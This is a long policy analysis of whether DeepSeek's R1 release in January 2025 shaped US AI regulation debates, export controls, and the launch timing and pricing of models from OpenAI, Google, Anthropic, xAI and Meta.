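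On 11 February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety. He warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry" (Vance, 2025, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*), but did not use R1 as an example. The complete speech, published as *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit* (2025), does not contain the words "DeepSeek" or "China".

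Vance warned his audience about cheap technology that authoritarian governments subsidise and export, such as surveillance cameras and 5G equipment, and listeners could easily infer that he meant China. But he described the United States as the leader in AI, and said that strict rules would discourage investment and protect large companies from smaller rivals. That argument did not depend on a Chinese company catching up. *Vance rails against 'excessive' regulation at Paris AI summit* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025) mentions DeepSeek but does not attribute the reference to Vance. His speech is good evidence of the administration's views, but it gives little reason to think that R1 shaped them.

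### Had Biden's order held American companies back?

Sacks's claim depends on how much the order, which Biden signed in October 2023, required of American companies. Under its main provision for advanced models, a company had to tell the government when it trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and to share the results of its safety tests. No leading model of the time had used that much computing. Companies did not need a licence or government approval to release a model.

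OpenAI had not complained that this was a heavy burden. In an August 2024 letter to a California legislator, it called the order a "landmark" and said that its voluntary commitments had reinforced the company's existing practices (OpenAI, 2024). OpenAI had a reason to praise the order, because it was arguing that federal action made a state law unnecessary, but it would probably have been less warm if the order had seriously slowed it down.

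Sacks also implied that Chinese companies worked without such rules. Meyer pointed out that China had recently adopted extensive safety regulations for AI companies. Those regulations differ considerably from the American rules, since much of their purpose is to control what chatbots tell the public, but DeepSeek still built R1 in a country that regulated AI.

Cruz later made a better version of the argument at a Senate hearing in May 2025. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, he said that the order had presented AI as dangerous and had encouraged state legislatures to propose audits, risk assessments and certification. On this view, the order was harmful because of the stricter rules it might lead to. That could be a reason to oppose those rules, but it cannot explain R1, because no state had yet put such requirements on the developers of the most advanced models.

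The timing also rules out R1 as a cause of the revocation, which Sacks used R1 to defend afterwards. Trump revoked the order on 20 January, the day DeepSeek released R1 and a week before most politicians had heard of it. The Republican party had promised the repeal in its 2024 platform.

### OpenAI's submission of 13 March 2025

The most detailed corporate argument came from OpenAI. The White House had asked for suggestions for a national AI plan, and Lehane (2025), the company's head of global affairs, replied with 15 pages that mention DeepSeek repeatedly. His case for relief from state laws has three steps:

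- R1 shows that America's lead in AI "is not wide and is narrowing".
- State AI laws give Chinese developers an advantage, because states can enforce them more easily against American companies.
- Congress should therefore exempt companies from state rules on the security of advanced models if they share information with the federal government voluntarily.

Lehane wrote, without exaggerating R1's ability, that it was at best level with several American models. He said it mattered because it showed how close the competition was. His claim that the American lead was narrow agrees fairly well with estimates from outside OpenAI, such as Epoch AI's guess of six months.

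R1 alone is weaker evidence that the lead was narrowing, because one measurement cannot show a trend. DeepSeek matched o1 about four months after OpenAI introduced o1-preview, and earlier gaps seem to have been longer, which supports the claim that the lead was narrowing. But OpenAI had announced a much stronger model, o3, in December 2024, so comparing R1 with the models on sale in January made OpenAI look closer to its rivals than it was.

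It is harder to infer from a narrow lead that state laws are harmful. Lehane cited California's SB 1047 as an example of the rules he meant. The bill would have required developers of very expensive models to write and follow safety plans, and would have let the state's attorney general sue those that did not. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. No law of this kind was in force while DeepSeek was catching up, so such laws cannot have helped it.

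Lehane's argument was about the future, and part of it is sound. SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. The usual rule of thumb is six operations per active weight per training token. With 37 billion active weights and 14.8 trillion tokens, V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, around a thirtieth of the threshold. Its final training run also cost less than $6 million. The law would therefore not have covered a model about as good as o1, while it probably would have covered OpenAI's largest models.

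California would also have struggled to punish a company in Hangzhou, and could not have recalled weights that people had already downloaded. But the exemption would have covered small training runs in any country, so an American company that trained a model as cheaply as DeepSeek would have been exempt too.

Lehane also did not estimate how much of a burden compliance would be. OpenAI already had a safety framework and hired outside experts to attack its models before release. For a company that does this work anyway, a legal duty adds paperwork, the risk of a lawsuit and less freedom to stop doing it. These burdens are real, but Lehane did not show that they were large enough to decide a race with China.

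Lehane cited the 781 AI bills that state legislators had introduced by then. That figure makes the burden look much larger than it was, because most bills never become law and many of these had nothing to do with the security of advanced models. Texas and California, for instance, were both considering bills on discrimination by AI systems (Meyer, 2025, *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules*). Lehane's proposed exemption would not have affected most of the 781 bills.

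The last step of the argument, from the burden of state laws to a voluntary scheme, does not follow, because Congress could replace 50 different sets of rules with one binding set. Lehane proposed a "purely voluntary" arrangement in which the Department of Commerce would give companies a single point of contact, help them test their models and share secret intelligence about threats. Companies that took part would get protection from liability, including the exemption from state rules.

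Such a scheme could have improved safety, because government experts know more about biological and nuclear weapons than OpenAI's staff do and might have helped a company find dangers it would otherwise have missed. But the proposal would have let companies replace a legal duty with discussions with the government, and nothing in it would have stopped them from releasing a model that did badly in those tests.

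Elsewhere in the same document, Lehane used DeepSeek to argue for more restriction. He wanted the government to keep controlling chip exports to China and work with allies to ban Huawei's chips. He also warned that DeepSeek's models were more willing to explain how to commit crimes such as identity fraud. OpenAI therefore presented R1 as both a dangerous product with weak safeguards and a reason to relax the rules on DeepSeek's American competitors.

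### What OpenAI had asked for before R1

Lehane wrote that his proposals came from OpenAI's Economic Blueprint, except those on copyright, which updated it. OpenAI had published the Blueprint, *AI in America* (2025), on 13 January, a week before R1. It already proposed that companies working voluntarily with national security agencies should receive preemption from state rules on the risks those agencies handle.

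| OpenAI document | What it asked for | How it used China | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter against SB 1047, August 2024 | Federal rules for advanced models in place of state rules | Federal rules would help America keep its advantage | Not yet released |
| Economic Blueprint, 13 January 2025 | Exemption from some state rules for companies that cooperate voluntarily | Investors might put their money into Chinese-backed projects | Not yet released |
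| Submission to the White House, 13 March 2025 | The same exemption, with other protection from liability | State laws give Chinese developers an advantage | Named as proof of a narrowing lead |
| Letter to Governor Newsom, August 2025 | California should accept a federal safety agreement as compliance | Chinese companies would ignore state laws and gain from them | Not named |

OpenAI's request changed most between August 2024 and January 2025. In its August letter against SB 1047, OpenAI supported federal regulation and several bills in Congress, including one to give the government's AI Safety Institute a basis in law. By January it wanted a voluntary route that included an exemption from state rules. *Star-Spangled AI*, a critical review by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that OpenAI was conceding very little in exchange for total preemption of state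 safety rules.

Trump's election victory is a much simpler explanation than DeepSeek's influence. OpenAI had been dealing with an administration that wanted some regulation, and now faced one that had promised to repeal it. DeepSeek could still have played a part, since it released its November preview and V3 during those months.

After R1, OpenAI's position changed mainly on copyright. Lehane argued that if Chinese developers could train on any data while American courts denied American companies that freedom, the race would be "effectively over". He cited DeepSeek as evidence that the American lead was not secure. But authors and publishers were already suing AI companies over training data, and a victory for them could have been very expensive for OpenAI. Copyright also has little to do with the tests and safeguards that R1 might have eroded.

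OpenAI kept citing China as a reason not to regulate AI after it stopped mentioning R1. In its letter to Newsom that August, OpenAI (2025) said that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey state laws and would benefit if their American competitors had to. R1 had made this argument more persuasive for a few months, but OpenAI had used a version of it before R1 was released.

### Altman in the Senate

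On 8 May 2025 Altman testified at a hearing that Cruz had called "winning the AI race". He told senators that American models were the best in the world, but their lead was "not a huge amount of time", as quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation. Altman and executives from Microsoft, AMD and the data-centre company CoreWeave all urged Congress to regulate lightly.

The IAPP reported that Altman thought the industry could work out the right standards itself. Cruz went further, calling standards a "code word for regulation", and promised a bill to prevent what he considered needless regulation by the states. In an interview afterwards, he said that the winner of the race would dominate the coming decades economically and militarily, according to Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*.

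Two years earlier, Altman had told another Senate committee that the government should create an agency to license the most powerful models. R1 came between the two hearings, but so did SB 1047 and the election. OpenAI's letter of August 2024 and its Blueprint show that the company was changing its position step by step before R1 appeared.

The size of America's lead also seems to have had little influence on what opponents of regulation wanted. In mid-2025 Sacks said China was three to six months behind (PC Gamer, *Trump's AI czar echoes Jen-Hsun*). In June 2026 he put the gap at six to nine months (Fox Business, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*), but he still warned that strict rules could make America lose the race.

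### Export controls as the lesson of R1

Amodei used the same release to call for more government action. In his essay on DeepSeek and export controls, he argued that it made limits on selling advanced chips to China more important. Many commentators had concluded the opposite, because DeepSeek had done so well despite those limits.

Amodei argued that cheaper training does not remove the need for chips, because developers usually spend as much as before, or more, and get a better model for the money. He expected that AI better than almost all people at almost everything would require millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and might arrive in 2026 or 2027.

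DeepSeek had shown that Chinese engineers could match American ones, but the American government could still influence the supply of chips. Amodei thought that if China could get millions of chips, both countries would have powerful AI, and China might concentrate more of it on military uses. If China could not get them, he thought the United States and its allies would lead, at least for a time.

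He did not accept that R1 proved the controls had failed. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, and he thought some were still allowed under the rules, some had shipped before a ban, and some had probably been smuggled in. He saw this as a reason to close the gaps in the controls.

Thierer drew the opposite conclusion and warned that controls might speed up China's development of its own chips. The evidence available in January 2025 was inconclusive. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Meyer that the controls had so far cut China's training capacity by only 10% to 15% and might take another year or two to have their full effect. DeepSeek had named access to chips as its biggest bottleneck.

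Amodei's proposal fits the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues better than the case for deregulation does. In that model, a leader that is further ahead can take more precautions without losing the race. Export controls are meant to extend the lead by slowing the follower, which doesn't require the leader to give up any safeguards, whereas looser rules are meant to speed up the leader, partly by weakening the safeguards that the lead was supposed to protect.

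The Trump administration followed neither view consistently. In April 2025 it restricted sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits. It scrapped Biden's last and broadest export rule in May, then allowed H20 sales to China again in July.

### The case for cooperation with China

In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, published on the legal website Lawfare, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argued that a close contest is a reason to stop racing. They compared the contest to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish should run if the opponent has ten miles to go, but if both runners are at the starting line and can agree to cancel the race, they should.

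If R1 lowered America's chance of winning an AI race, it made an agreement to cancel the race more attractive, provided that China would also accept one. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing is worth −2, and cancelling is worth 0. For a country with a 95% chance of winning, the expected value of racing is 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85. With a 50% chance, it is 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5. With these values, racing is better than cancelling only if the chance of winning is above two-thirds.

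Goldstein and Salib considered the objection that each improvement in AI might bring a larger gain than the last. A country whose AI is 5% better might gain 5% more of the world's output, while one whose AI is 10% better might gain 20%. They replied that the country far ahead would then have the strongest reason to invest. Two countries with equally good AI would gain the least from each extra dollar, and each could cancel out the other's effort by matching it.

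Their reply works if both sides can see and match what the other does. If one side can invest in secret, it has a strong reason to break the tie before the rewards start to grow. Goldstein and Salib therefore proposed a joint American and Chinese laboratory with shared profits and control. It would be open enough for both governments to know that no one else had a better model. They pointed to New START, the treaty under which the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear forces, and admitted that those arrangements had broken down after Russia invaded Ukraine.

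Although cheap models such as R1 seem to make secret AI development easier, Goldstein and Salib argued that the best models would still need large, visible data centres, because a company able to match o1 with few chips could do far better with many. Amodei similarly argued that savings go into better models. He wanted to use the visibility of chips to keep China behind, while Goldstein and Salib wanted to use it to check compliance with an agreement. Both positions are compatible with strict domestic safety rules.

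### The defeat of the federal moratorium

In his first new order on AI, signed on 23 January 2025, Trump asked officials for the plan to which OpenAI later contributed. He signed it three days after R1's release but four days before the crash. R1 more plausibly influenced the effort to block state laws, because that effort took shape after the alarm over R1.

In May 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws to a large tax and spending bill. The moratorium came from the Energy and Commerce Committee, whose chairman, Brett Guthrie, had recently described China's rapid progress in computing as an existential threat. Jay Obernolte, who had chaired the House hearing on DeepSeek, was also urging Congress to act before the states produced 50 different standards.

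These connections suggest that R1 helped the moratorium's supporters make their case, but they do not show that the proposal originated with R1. Thierer had published the idea a year earlier, and companies had been complaining about a patchwork of state laws since at least the fight over SB 1047.

The House passed the bill on 22 May. In the Senate, Cruz rewrote the moratorium so that states enforcing their AI laws would risk losing federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, negotiated a shorter moratorium with him but then abandoned it because she thought it would still threaten laws that protect children and musicians. On 1 July, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. Fear of China had not persuaded most Republicans to stop the states from regulating AI. In late 2025, Republican leaders tried and failed to attach a similar measure to the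 annual defence bill.

### New laws in California and New York

California then passed the kind of law that the moratorium would have blocked. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and is strictest for those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and release a report with each new advanced model. They must also tell the state about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law protects employees who report dangers, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

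SB 53 made some of the companies' voluntary promises legally binding, though each company still writes its own framework. The law is weaker than SB 1047, which would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. But Newsom had vetoed that bill four months before R1 was released. OpenAI asked California to accept federal agreements as compliance, which had only a small effect. The state may accept equivalent federal rules for incident reports, but companies must still publish their frameworks.

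New York followed with the RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025 and Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. It requires covered developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours. After R1, the two states placed more legal duties on the leading developers than any state had before. The laws might have been stricter without R1, but California's main retreat from stricter rules came too early for R1 to have caused it.

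### The order against state laws and the federal bills of 2026

Trump responded to the defeat of the moratorium with an executive order in December 2025. It directed the Justice Department to set up a group to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the laws it considered most burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order describes a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI but does not name DeepSeek.

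An executive order cannot cancel a state law. Lehane had acknowledged in a footnote to OpenAI's submission that preemption would need an act of Congress. Trump could threaten lawsuits and withhold money, but SB 53 would remain in force unless a court blocked it or Congress preempted it.

In June 2026 Trump signed a further order, which Fox Business described as a voluntary framework for companies to share certain advanced models with the government. OpenAI had proposed similar cooperation in 2025 in return for an exemption from state laws, which a president could not grant. When another strong Chinese model, Kimi K3, appeared the next month, Sacks again argued that regulation would help China (Axios, *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*, 2026).

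Proposals for federal law differed widely. Senator Cruz presented his SANDBOX Act in a Senate Commerce Committee press release, *Sen. Cruz*, as a way to make new uses of AI easier where outdated federal rules blocked them. Anthropic wanted stricter rules. In June 2026 it proposed letting the government block advanced models that failed independent safety tests, according to Axios. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a general law on advanced AI, so companies did not have the exemption from state rules that Lehane had requested.

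## Whether launches were brought forward

Late on 27 January 2025, the day of the share crash, Sam Altman called R1 "an impressive model" and promised that OpenAI would deliver much better ones. The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’* quotes him as adding, "we will pull up some releases".

Altman did not say which releases he meant or by how much OpenAI would bring them forward. He also had to reassure investors, who had spent the day doubting the importance of computing power. That evening he argued that it mattered more than ever to OpenAI's success, according to Axios' *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models*. To tell whether he kept the promise, one has to compare what OpenAI released with what it had planned before R1.

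Over the next three months, OpenAI released o3-mini, a research tool called deep research, GPT-4.5 and the full version of o3. Before R1, it had given rough release dates only for o3-mini and o3, so only those two launches can be compared directly with earlier plans.

### o3-mini

OpenAI announced o3 and the smaller, cheaper o3-mini on 20 December 2024. Altman said the company planned to launch o3-mini around the end of January and the full o3 shortly after, according to the news site Quartz. In the meantime, outside researchers could apply to test both models for safety.

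On 17 January, three days before DeepSeek released R1, Altman wrote that OpenAI had finalised a version of o3-mini, was beginning the release process and planned to ship it in "~a couple of weeks". He also thanked the outside safety researchers who had tested the model. Windows Central's *"It's very good": Sam Altman says OpenAI will launch o3 mini* (2025) prints his post in full. On 31 January, 14 days after the post, OpenAI made the model available to developers and ChatGPT users, including those who did not pay (OpenAI, 2025).

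Many people saw the launch of o3-mini as a response to DeepSeek. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN 47*, said OpenAI had "responded to DeepSeek-R1" by releasing the model. Wired, citing anonymous sources, reported that OpenAI had brought the date forward because of R1, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes its o3-mini reasoning model generally available* (2025). OpenAI maintained that it had kept to its original schedule, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Reasoning in High Gear*. Shortly before the launch, BGR's *Forget DeepSeek AI, When Is ChatGPT O3-Mini Coming Out?* had also pointed out that a release at that time would be on schedule.

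The dates support OpenAI's account. The launch on 31 January fit both of Altman's statements, since it came two weeks after 17 January and at the end of the month. If "a couple of weeks" meant three, the launch came a week before a planned date of 7 February. OpenAI could have gained more than about a week only if it was privately planning for a later date than the one Altman gave three days before R1 came out.

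Wired's sources and OpenAI could both be right. If the launch had slipped internally to early February and managers moved it back to 31 January after the alarm over R1, employees would have felt rushed, while OpenAI could truthfully have said that it met its original date. AI companies often miss their dates, and R1 may have stopped OpenAI from missing this one. Outsiders cannot measure such an effect because they don't know how late the launch would otherwise have been.

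Even if OpenAI had brought the launch forward by a week, it could have cut little safety testing. The outside testers had finished their work and the version was final before R1 appeared, so OpenAI could have saved time only on the last steps, such as its own final checks and preparing its servers.

Wired also described haste at OpenAI that was unrelated to DeepSeek, in the launch of o1 months before R1. According to SiliconANGLE's summary, the company traded some "experimental rigor" for speed and deployed o1 on software not designed for commercial use.

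### The full version of o3

OpenAI repeatedly changed its plans for the full o3, and customers waited longer for it than the company had first suggested. The model would have been OpenAI's most impressive answer to DeepSeek, with a competitive programming rating of 2727, compared with 2029 for R1.

| Date | OpenAI's plan for the full o3 |
|---|---|
| 20 December 2024 | Release it shortly after o3-mini |
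| Early 2025 | Release it in February or March |
| 31 January 2025 | Release it in "more than a few weeks, less than a few months" |
| 12 February 2025 | Drop the separate release and build o3 into GPT-5 |
| 4 April 2025 | Release it separately after all, in about two weeks |
| 16 April 2025 | Released, together with the smaller o4-mini |

Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, gave the estimate of February or March, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI to Unify AI Models with GPT-5 Launch* (2025). The vaguer estimate came from a question-and-answer session on Reddit, which Mowshowitz summarised in *o3-mini Early Days and the OpenAI AMA*. He thought o3 would probably come soon "given the whole r1 situation", and guessed that OpenAI's answer meant about a month.

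OpenAI released o3 75 days after o3-mini, more than two weeks after the end of Weil's window. "Shortly after" is vague, but eleven weeks is a long time for a company that had announced o3 only three months after o1. The model therefore came later than first announced, even though R1 had given OpenAI a reason to hurry.

Altman explained the February decision as a way to simplify OpenAI's products. His post, reproduced by the software developer and blogger Willison (2025), said that OpenAI hated making users choose from a list of models and wanted one system that knew when to think for a long time. Under this plan, users who wanted o3 as a general-purpose model would have had to wait for GPT-5, which OpenAI did not release until August. A company determined to beat DeepSeek to market would probably not have chosen a plan with that delay.

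When Altman reversed the decision in April, he said combining everything into one system had been harder than OpenAI had thought. He also wanted enough computing capacity for the demand he expected, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5 is on hold as OpenAI changes plans* (2025). Altman also said o3 had improved significantly since its internal test phase, according to The Decoder.

The reversal brought o3 forward compared with the February plan, so it could count as an acceleration. If a rival prompted the change, it was more likely Google than DeepSeek, because Google had released a strong reasoning model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, only ten days earlier, while R1 was already two and a half months old.

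### Deep research and GPT-4.5

Altman's promise best fits deep research, an agent that searches the web for many minutes and writes a long report. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) dates the release to 2 February, six days after his post. OpenAI had not announced a launch date before R1, so it could have moved the launch without outsiders noticing.

OpenAI also had a good reason to show off deep research that week. The tool scored 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, nearly three times R1's score, although it had the advantage of being able to search the web. It ran on a version of o3, so some customers got o3 shortly after o3-mini, but only within deep research and for a small number of questions.

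The evidence that R1 moved the date is only circumstantial. Dawn's *OpenAI announces new ‘deep research’ tool for ChatGPT* (2025) presents the launch against the background of competition from DeepSeek, but describes no change of schedule. Altman was in Tokyo at the time to promote a joint venture with the investor SoftBank and meet Japan's prime minister, and OpenAI may have timed the launch to suit the trip. It was also competing with an American rival, Google, which had released a similar tool with the same name in December. OpenAI could not have built such an agent in six days, so at most R1 affected when it released a nearly finished product.

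GPT-4.5 is a weaker candidate. It was an ordinary language model, not a reasoning model. On 12 February Altman said that it would come within weeks, and OpenAI released it on 27 February. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*, called it one of the company's most anticipated products and noted that its capabilities already lagged behind those of competitors. OpenAI had given no official date before R1, so any change can't be calculated. But the long wait and the lag behind competitors suggest that the release was probably late rather than early.

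Some of the speeding-up in OpenAI's releases in 2025 was part of a trend that predated R1. At the World Economic Forum in Davos, the week R1 came out, Weil said that OpenAI had taken only three months to get from o1 to o3 and that he expected the next cycles to be shorter, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is already training o4 and expects another big jump in capabilities*. OpenAI was already training o3's successor.

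### OpenAI's "code red"

R1 did affect what people at OpenAI worked on. In a December 2025 interview, Altman said that the company had declared a "code red" when DeepSeek became prominent early that year (PC Gamer's *Sam Altman says Google is still a huge threat*). Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told Bloomberg the same month that in a code red, managers tell employees to drop lower-priority tasks and concentrate on a single goal (*OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says*, 2025).

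Altman's recollection in December 2025 is stronger evidence than the promise of January 2025, because by then he no longer needed to calm anyone about DeepSeek. It makes the existing-plans account, on which developers carried on much as before, too simple for OpenAI. But a code red moves staff from one job to another, so it can speed up one product, delay the rest, and take people away from safety work. Altman's recollection does not show which of these happened. He described code reds as routine and expected one or two a year for a long time. The one in December 2025 followed a successful release by Google.

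One product change is easier to connect with R1 than the timing of launches is. In the Reddit session, OpenAI's staff promised to show users a more detailed version of their models' reasoning, which OpenAI could do without moving any launch. Mowshowitz credited R1 with changing the staff's minds.

### Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta

The other four developers also released important models in these months. The table compares their launches with any dates they had announced before R1.

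| Developer and model | Date announced before 20 January 2025 | Actual date | Public evidence that R1 moved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google: Gemini 2.0 Flash, general release | January 2025 | 5 February | None |
| xAI: Grok 3 | End of 2024 | 17 February | None |
| Anthropic: Claude 3.7 Sonnet | None | 24 February | None |
| Google: Gemini 2.5 Pro, experimental version | None | 25 March | None |
| Meta: Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | Early 2025 | 5 April | Reports of a redesign prompted by R1, which would have caused delay |
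| Meta: Llama 4 Behemoth | None | Not released by the end of April | None that it came sooner |

No model with a previously announced launch date was released before that date. Google missed its target for Gemini 2.0 Flash by a few days, and xAI released Grok 3 about seven weeks after its target of the end of 2024. Anthropic and Google announced no dates in advance for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so outsiders cannot use this comparison to check whether either launch was moved, even by several weeks.

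Meta's reaction was the most visible. On 27 January, *Meta is reportedly scrambling 'war rooms' of engineers* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) relayed a report from the technology news site The Information that Meta had set up four teams to study DeepSeek. Two were to find out how DeepSeek had cut the cost of developing and running its models, according to Neowin's *Meta creates four 'war rooms' to unravel how DeepSeek is outperforming rivals*. A third studied what data DeepSeek might have used, and the fourth considered how to redesign Llama. Meta responded that it had regularly evaluated all competing models since forming its generative AI group.

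That answer understates what seems to have been a real change of direction. In July 2025, CNBC reported that R1 had caught Meta off guard and led it to reconsider Llama's basic design (quoted in Siegler, *Meta's 'MoE' Mistake*). Earlier Llama models were "dense", meaning they used all their weights for every token, whereas DeepSeek's used a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only a fraction of them. According to CNBC's unnamed sources, some of Meta's staff wanted to keep the dense design, but the company switched, partly because of DeepSeek's innovations and partly because it hoped to overtake OpenAI.

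If this account is right, R1 probably delayed Llama 4, since a design change on this scale usually means repeating the main training run, the slowest and most expensive part of the work. But some of the change may have begun before R1, because Meta released the first Llama 4 models only 75 days after it, a short time to redesign, train and refine models of this size. Meta may already have been working on a mixture-of-experts design, or may have started one when DeepSeek published V3 in December.

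On 4 April, The Information reported that Meta had postponed Llama 4 at least twice and could do so again. During development, the model had done worse than Meta hoped on technical benchmarks, particularly in reasoning and maths, and Meta worried that it was worse than OpenAI's models at spoken conversation. R1 had raised expectations for reasoning and maths in an open model, so it could have contributed to the delay even apart from the redesign. Android Central's *Meta's Llama 4 model is running behind schedule* says that Meta came under more pressure after DeepSeek's arrival.

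Meta released Llama 4 on a Saturday, the day after that report and more than three weeks before LlamaCon, its conference for developers. Observers had widely expected the launch to happen there, according to *Llama 4 is a technical triumph and a strategic stumble*. When users had trouble with versions hosted by other companies, a Meta vice-president said that Meta had released the models "as soon as they were ready" and that the hosts would need several days to adjust.

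Llama 4 was therefore behind schedule, but its launch looked rushed. A company that has already missed its dates is under more pressure to finish, so a late launch is weak evidence that the developer took its time at the end. It is good evidence, though, that R1 did not bring the date forward.

Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, was even later. Meta never publicly committed to a release date, but its internal target slipped to June and then to the autumn or later, because engineers struggled to improve the model enough (Fortune's *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*, 2025). CNBC reported that executives considered building a stronger closed model instead of releasing Behemoth. Of the five developers, Meta most clearly struggled to release anything sooner.

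### Why a crowded calendar proves little

Between 31 January and 16 April, the five companies made at least nine notable launches, or almost one a week. This may look like the rush that Altman had promised. GuruFocus' *Meta Targets April Launch for Llama 4 Despite AI Performance Hurdles*, for example, cites Gemini 2.5 to show how fast the field had moved since Meta's last release in December.

But the number of launches is a poor measure of acceleration. If a company plans to release models on 1 March and 1 April, and R1 leads it to release both two weeks early, it still releases two models. Another company might release four models over the same period, all of them late. To detect acceleration, we need to know the planned dates as well as the actual ones.

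American developers were also releasing products in quick succession before R1. In December 2024, OpenAI released the full version of o1, Google released the first version of Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Deep Research tool, and Meta released Llama 3.3. R1 was not yet publicly available, so it did not cause that month's pace.

Launches soon after R1 are especially easy to mistake for responses to it. Google released an improved version of its experimental reasoning model on 21 January, the day after R1, but it could not have trained and tested the model in a day. xAI and Anthropic launched Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February. Large models take months to train and refine, so both companies must have done much of the work before the alarm of 27 January. R1 could still have influenced the last few weeks before launch, when managers decide whether a model is ready.

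The companies also had a common reason to release similar products at about the same time. After OpenAI introduced o1, DeepSeek, Google, Anthropic and xAI all developed their own reasoning models, and several were likely to finish within months of each other. If that explains the timing, R1 was one result of o1, and most of the launches that followed R1 would have come that spring anyway.

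## Price cuts, free access and open weights

During 2025, OpenAI moved closer to DeepSeek by charging less for reasoning models, offering one for free, and publishing the weights of a language model for the first time since GPT-2 in 2019.

### What a reasoning model cost

Developers who build products on a model pay for each token, a word or part of a word, and output tokens cost more than input tokens. They also pay for the reasoning the model writes before its answer, even when that reasoning is hidden from them.

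OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini cost $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens when it launched in September 2024, according to *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*. Its successor o3-mini, released eleven days after R1, cost $1.10 and $4.40. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases o3-Mini, Bringing Smarter, Faster, and Cheaper Reasoning AI* reported that this was 63% less than o1-mini and 93% less than o1.

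Willison (2025) used o3-mini to summarise an online discussion and reported the cost in *OpenAI o3-mini, now available in LLM*. The job took 18,936 input tokens, which cost 2.08 cents, and 2,905 output tokens, which cost 1.28 cents, for a total of 3.36 cents. The last column of the table applies each model's prices to the same job.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Willison's summary |
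|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | $15.00 | $60.00 | 45.8 cents |
| o1-mini, at launch | $3.00 | $12.00 | 9.2 cents |
| o3-mini | $1.10 | $4.40 | 3.4 cents |
| DeepSeek R1 | $0.55 | $2.19 | 1.7 cents |

Actual costs would differ because some models reason at greater length than others, but R1 would have had to write about 3.6 times as many tokens as o3-mini to cost as much for this job. OpenAI therefore came much closer to DeepSeek's price but did not match it.

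It did so with a new, smaller model and left the price of o1 unchanged. A later price list, OpenAI's *o1-mini*, still shows o1 at $15 per million input tokens, although the price of o1-mini had by then fallen to match that of o3-mini. Epoch AI thought that most of the price gap between o1 and R1 came from OpenAI's large profit margins, and that DeepSeek was selling R1 at close to cost. If so, OpenAI could afford to charge less without making its models cheaper to run.

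### Were the cuts faster than the trend?

Prices were already falling steeply before R1. OpenAI (2024) launched o1-mini at a price 80% lower than o1-preview's, before DeepSeek had previewed a reasoning model. Altman wrote in his February 2025 essay *Three Observations* that the cost of using a given level of AI fell about tenfold every 12 months.

Altman's example was a 150-fold fall in the price per token between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which cannot be right as stated. In its o3-mini announcement, OpenAI claimed a 95% price reduction since GPT-4, or 20-fold, and o3-mini cost less than half as much as GPT-4o. He may have meant GPT-4o mini, a much smaller model.

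Researchers outside OpenAI also found that prices fell rapidly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks and found that it fell 13-fold a year. Coarser evidence suggested a similar rate since November 2021. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a five- to tenfold fall each year. An earlier estimate from Epoch AI ranged from ninefold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task and the score.

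The estimates are too far apart to show exactly what o3-mini would have cost without R1, but they allow a rough check. OpenAI released o3-mini 141 days after o1-mini, at a price per token 2.7 times lower. Over that time, a tenfold yearly fall would give a 10^(141/365), or 2.4-fold, drop, and a 13-fold yearly fall would give a 2.7-fold drop. If OpenAI had planned to charge $8.80 per million output tokens and halved the price because of R1, the planned drop would have been only 1.4-fold, well short of the trend.

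This comparison understates the fall, because o3-mini was also the better model. OpenAI reported that o3-mini at its medium setting matched o1 in maths, coding and science, for about a fourteenth of the price. Roodman and Bye found that prices fall fastest, by 66% a quarter, just after a level of performance first appears. Even at that rate, prices would fall only 5.3-fold in 141 days. R1 may explain some of the difference, but OpenAI had designed o3-mini as a small model for technical subjects and had already presented it in December as a cheaper option.

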